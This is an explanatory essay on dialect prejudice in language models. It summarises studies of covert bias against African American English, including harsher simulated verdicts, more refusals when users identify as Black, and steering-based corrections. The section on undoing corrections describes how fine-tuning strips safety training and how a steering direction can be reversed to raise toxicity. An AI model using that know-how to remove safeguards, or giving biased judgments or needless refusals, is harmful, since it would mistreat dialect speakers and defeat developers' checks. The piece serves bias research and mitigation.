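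The hidden stereotypes also affected decisions. All the models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court works like this, so the figures show the direction of the prejudice better than its likely effect. Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

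This is the strongest objection to relying on post-training, but it gives little reason to prefer deletion. Hofmann and colleagues argue that filtering and human feedback both target open racism, because developers know about it, and that neither deals with hidden racism. One of the models they tested, T5, was trained on C4, but the word list used to filter C4 was mostly sexual, so T5 is a weak test of filtering for racism. Still, a filter designed to detect abuse would probably keep text that merely portrays speakers of a dialect as uneducated.

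### Dialect prejudice in newer models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find that the problem persists. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, standard English got better scores for almost every trait. The differences were mostly small to moderate. The difference for articulateness, 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, was among the largest.

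The gap generally grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet side by side. In DeepSeek-V3, it was 52% larger on average, though the increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama that the researchers tried. A test that scores one applicant at a time would therefore underestimate the problem in hiring tools that rank candidates against each other.

Naming the dialect in a side-by-side prompt widened the gap further in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. This is compatible with the earlier finding that models are less prejudiced when race is explicit, although Kondapally and colleagues present it as a contradiction. A model may have learned to speak well of African Americans without learning to respect the dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) similarly reports that calling someone a dialect speaker increased the bias more than showing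 the dialect did, and that larger models in the same family were more biased.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, offer a possible reason why post-training misses dialect. They collected more than 24,000 answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. Saying "I'm Black" in the prompt led to more refusals. A request in African American English led to almost no refusals, but the answers were more negative on sensitive subjects. This suggests that safety training teaches models to react to words that name a group and not to how people write. The evidence is thin because a single wording, which began with "Yo" and spelled "with" as "wif", represented the whole dialect.

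Post-training may even add to the prejudice. It often uses a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer and then scores the language model's answers. Haq and Saldías cite work by Mire and colleagues (2025) in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language and tended to steer conversations towards mainstream English.

Asking a model to be fair does not reliably correct its bias. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 pairs of sentences and eight tasks, such as choosing adjectives or a job for the writer. With no correction, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "lazy" for 10 of the 15 writers in African American English and 3 of the 15 in standard English. Another language model scored every answer for bias from 1 to 10. The table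 shows how much higher the average score was for African American English.

| Correction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Instruction to ignore dialect and stereotypes | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Instruction to reason step by step about bias | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Separate steps to criticise and revise the answer | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

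The instructions helped Claude but widened the gap in Llama. Having the model criticise and revise its answer narrowed the gap in all three models, but required running the model three times. With so few sentences, differences of a few tenths may be due to chance. The pairs are also uneven. In one, even the "standard" sentence contains "ain't", and the versions differ only in "doing" and "doin".

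These studies mostly used small or older models, so they don't establish how prejudiced the strongest current models are. They do show that developers can't assume ordinary post-training has solved the problem.

### Correcting a dialect bias directly

Corrections aimed at dialect work better than general ones, but they are only partly effective. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give a tweet in African American English the same trait scores as its standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap narrowed for about half of the traits and widened for others. The results were no more consistent when it rated tweets side by side. The researchers list different traits as improved in different parts of the paper, so it is hard to conclude more than that the method helped with some traits.

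Steering has produced clearer gains on a narrower problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines six models with 14 to 70 billion weights that tend to continue in standard English even when the user writes in African American English. The researchers took 7,000 tweets in the dialect with standard English translations and averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction from standard English towards the dialect. They then found the four layers of each model that most affected its preference between the two, and added the direction there while the model was running.

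The models chose the continuation in the user's dialect 30% to 44% of the time before steering and 50% to 66% afterwards, while their choices for standard English changed by no more than 3 percentage points. General ability hardly changed, though Phi-3 became 19% worse at predicting standard English, as measured by perplexity. Three native speakers on the research team, who did not know which text was which, judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73% of comparisons and the original in 10%.

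Steering also made the models more consistent when they labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The two versions of a tweet got the same label 51% to 80% of the time before steering and 63% to 86% afterwards, so at least 14% of pairs still got different labels. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* doesn't test what the models assume about people who write in the dialect, so a steered model might write it fluently and still recommend its speakers for worse jobs.

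### How users can undo the correction

Anyone who downloads an open model can change it, and corrections are often easy to remove. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* cites research by Lee and colleagues (2024) showing that preference training leaves the mechanism behind toxic text in place, and that a simple shift in the activations can override the training. It also cites Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that further training can remove much of a model's safety training even when the user doesn't intend it. A company that trains an open model on its own documents could therefore bring back prejudice without noticing.

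Steering gives even less protection, because it isn't part of the weights. Without the steering step, anyone who runs the model trained on 4chan text gets the uncorrected version, which was more toxic than the model trained without that text. They could also reverse the steering direction to make the model even more toxic.

Filtering is in principle harder to undo than later correction, since the user would have to supply the missing text. This may not help much against prejudice, because abusive text is easy to find. But filtering at least makes a careless user less likely to bring out prejudice that correction would only have hidden.

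### When keeping the text is the better choice

Keeping prejudiced text makes most sense for a model that has to recognise prejudice and doesn't generate text for the public, such as a moderation tool. It is also better when the only available filter would remove a lot of harmless text by or about a small group. A developer can try to correct abusive output after training, but that correction won't supply a dialect or history missing from the training data.

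The developer of a chatbot or a hiring tool should also keep control of the finished model, so that users can't remove the correction, and should test for the prejudice that post-training tends to miss. The test should present matched texts in different dialects, both separately and side by side, and check the kinds of decisions the model will make in use. If the correction fails this test, the developer shouldn't release the model just because its toxicity score has fallen. Deleting abusive pages may not fix the failure, and the developer may have to add balanced examples or avoid using the model for such decisions.

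If the weights will be public, or the users are children, it is safer to delete the worst material before training, such as websites devoted to racial hatred, while keeping memoirs, news reports and rebuttals that quote abuse. The 4chan experiment does not justify adding toxic text to a commercial model's training data. The researchers advise against a toxic share as high as 25% and say developers should find the right amount by testing, which for a large model would mean training several versions.
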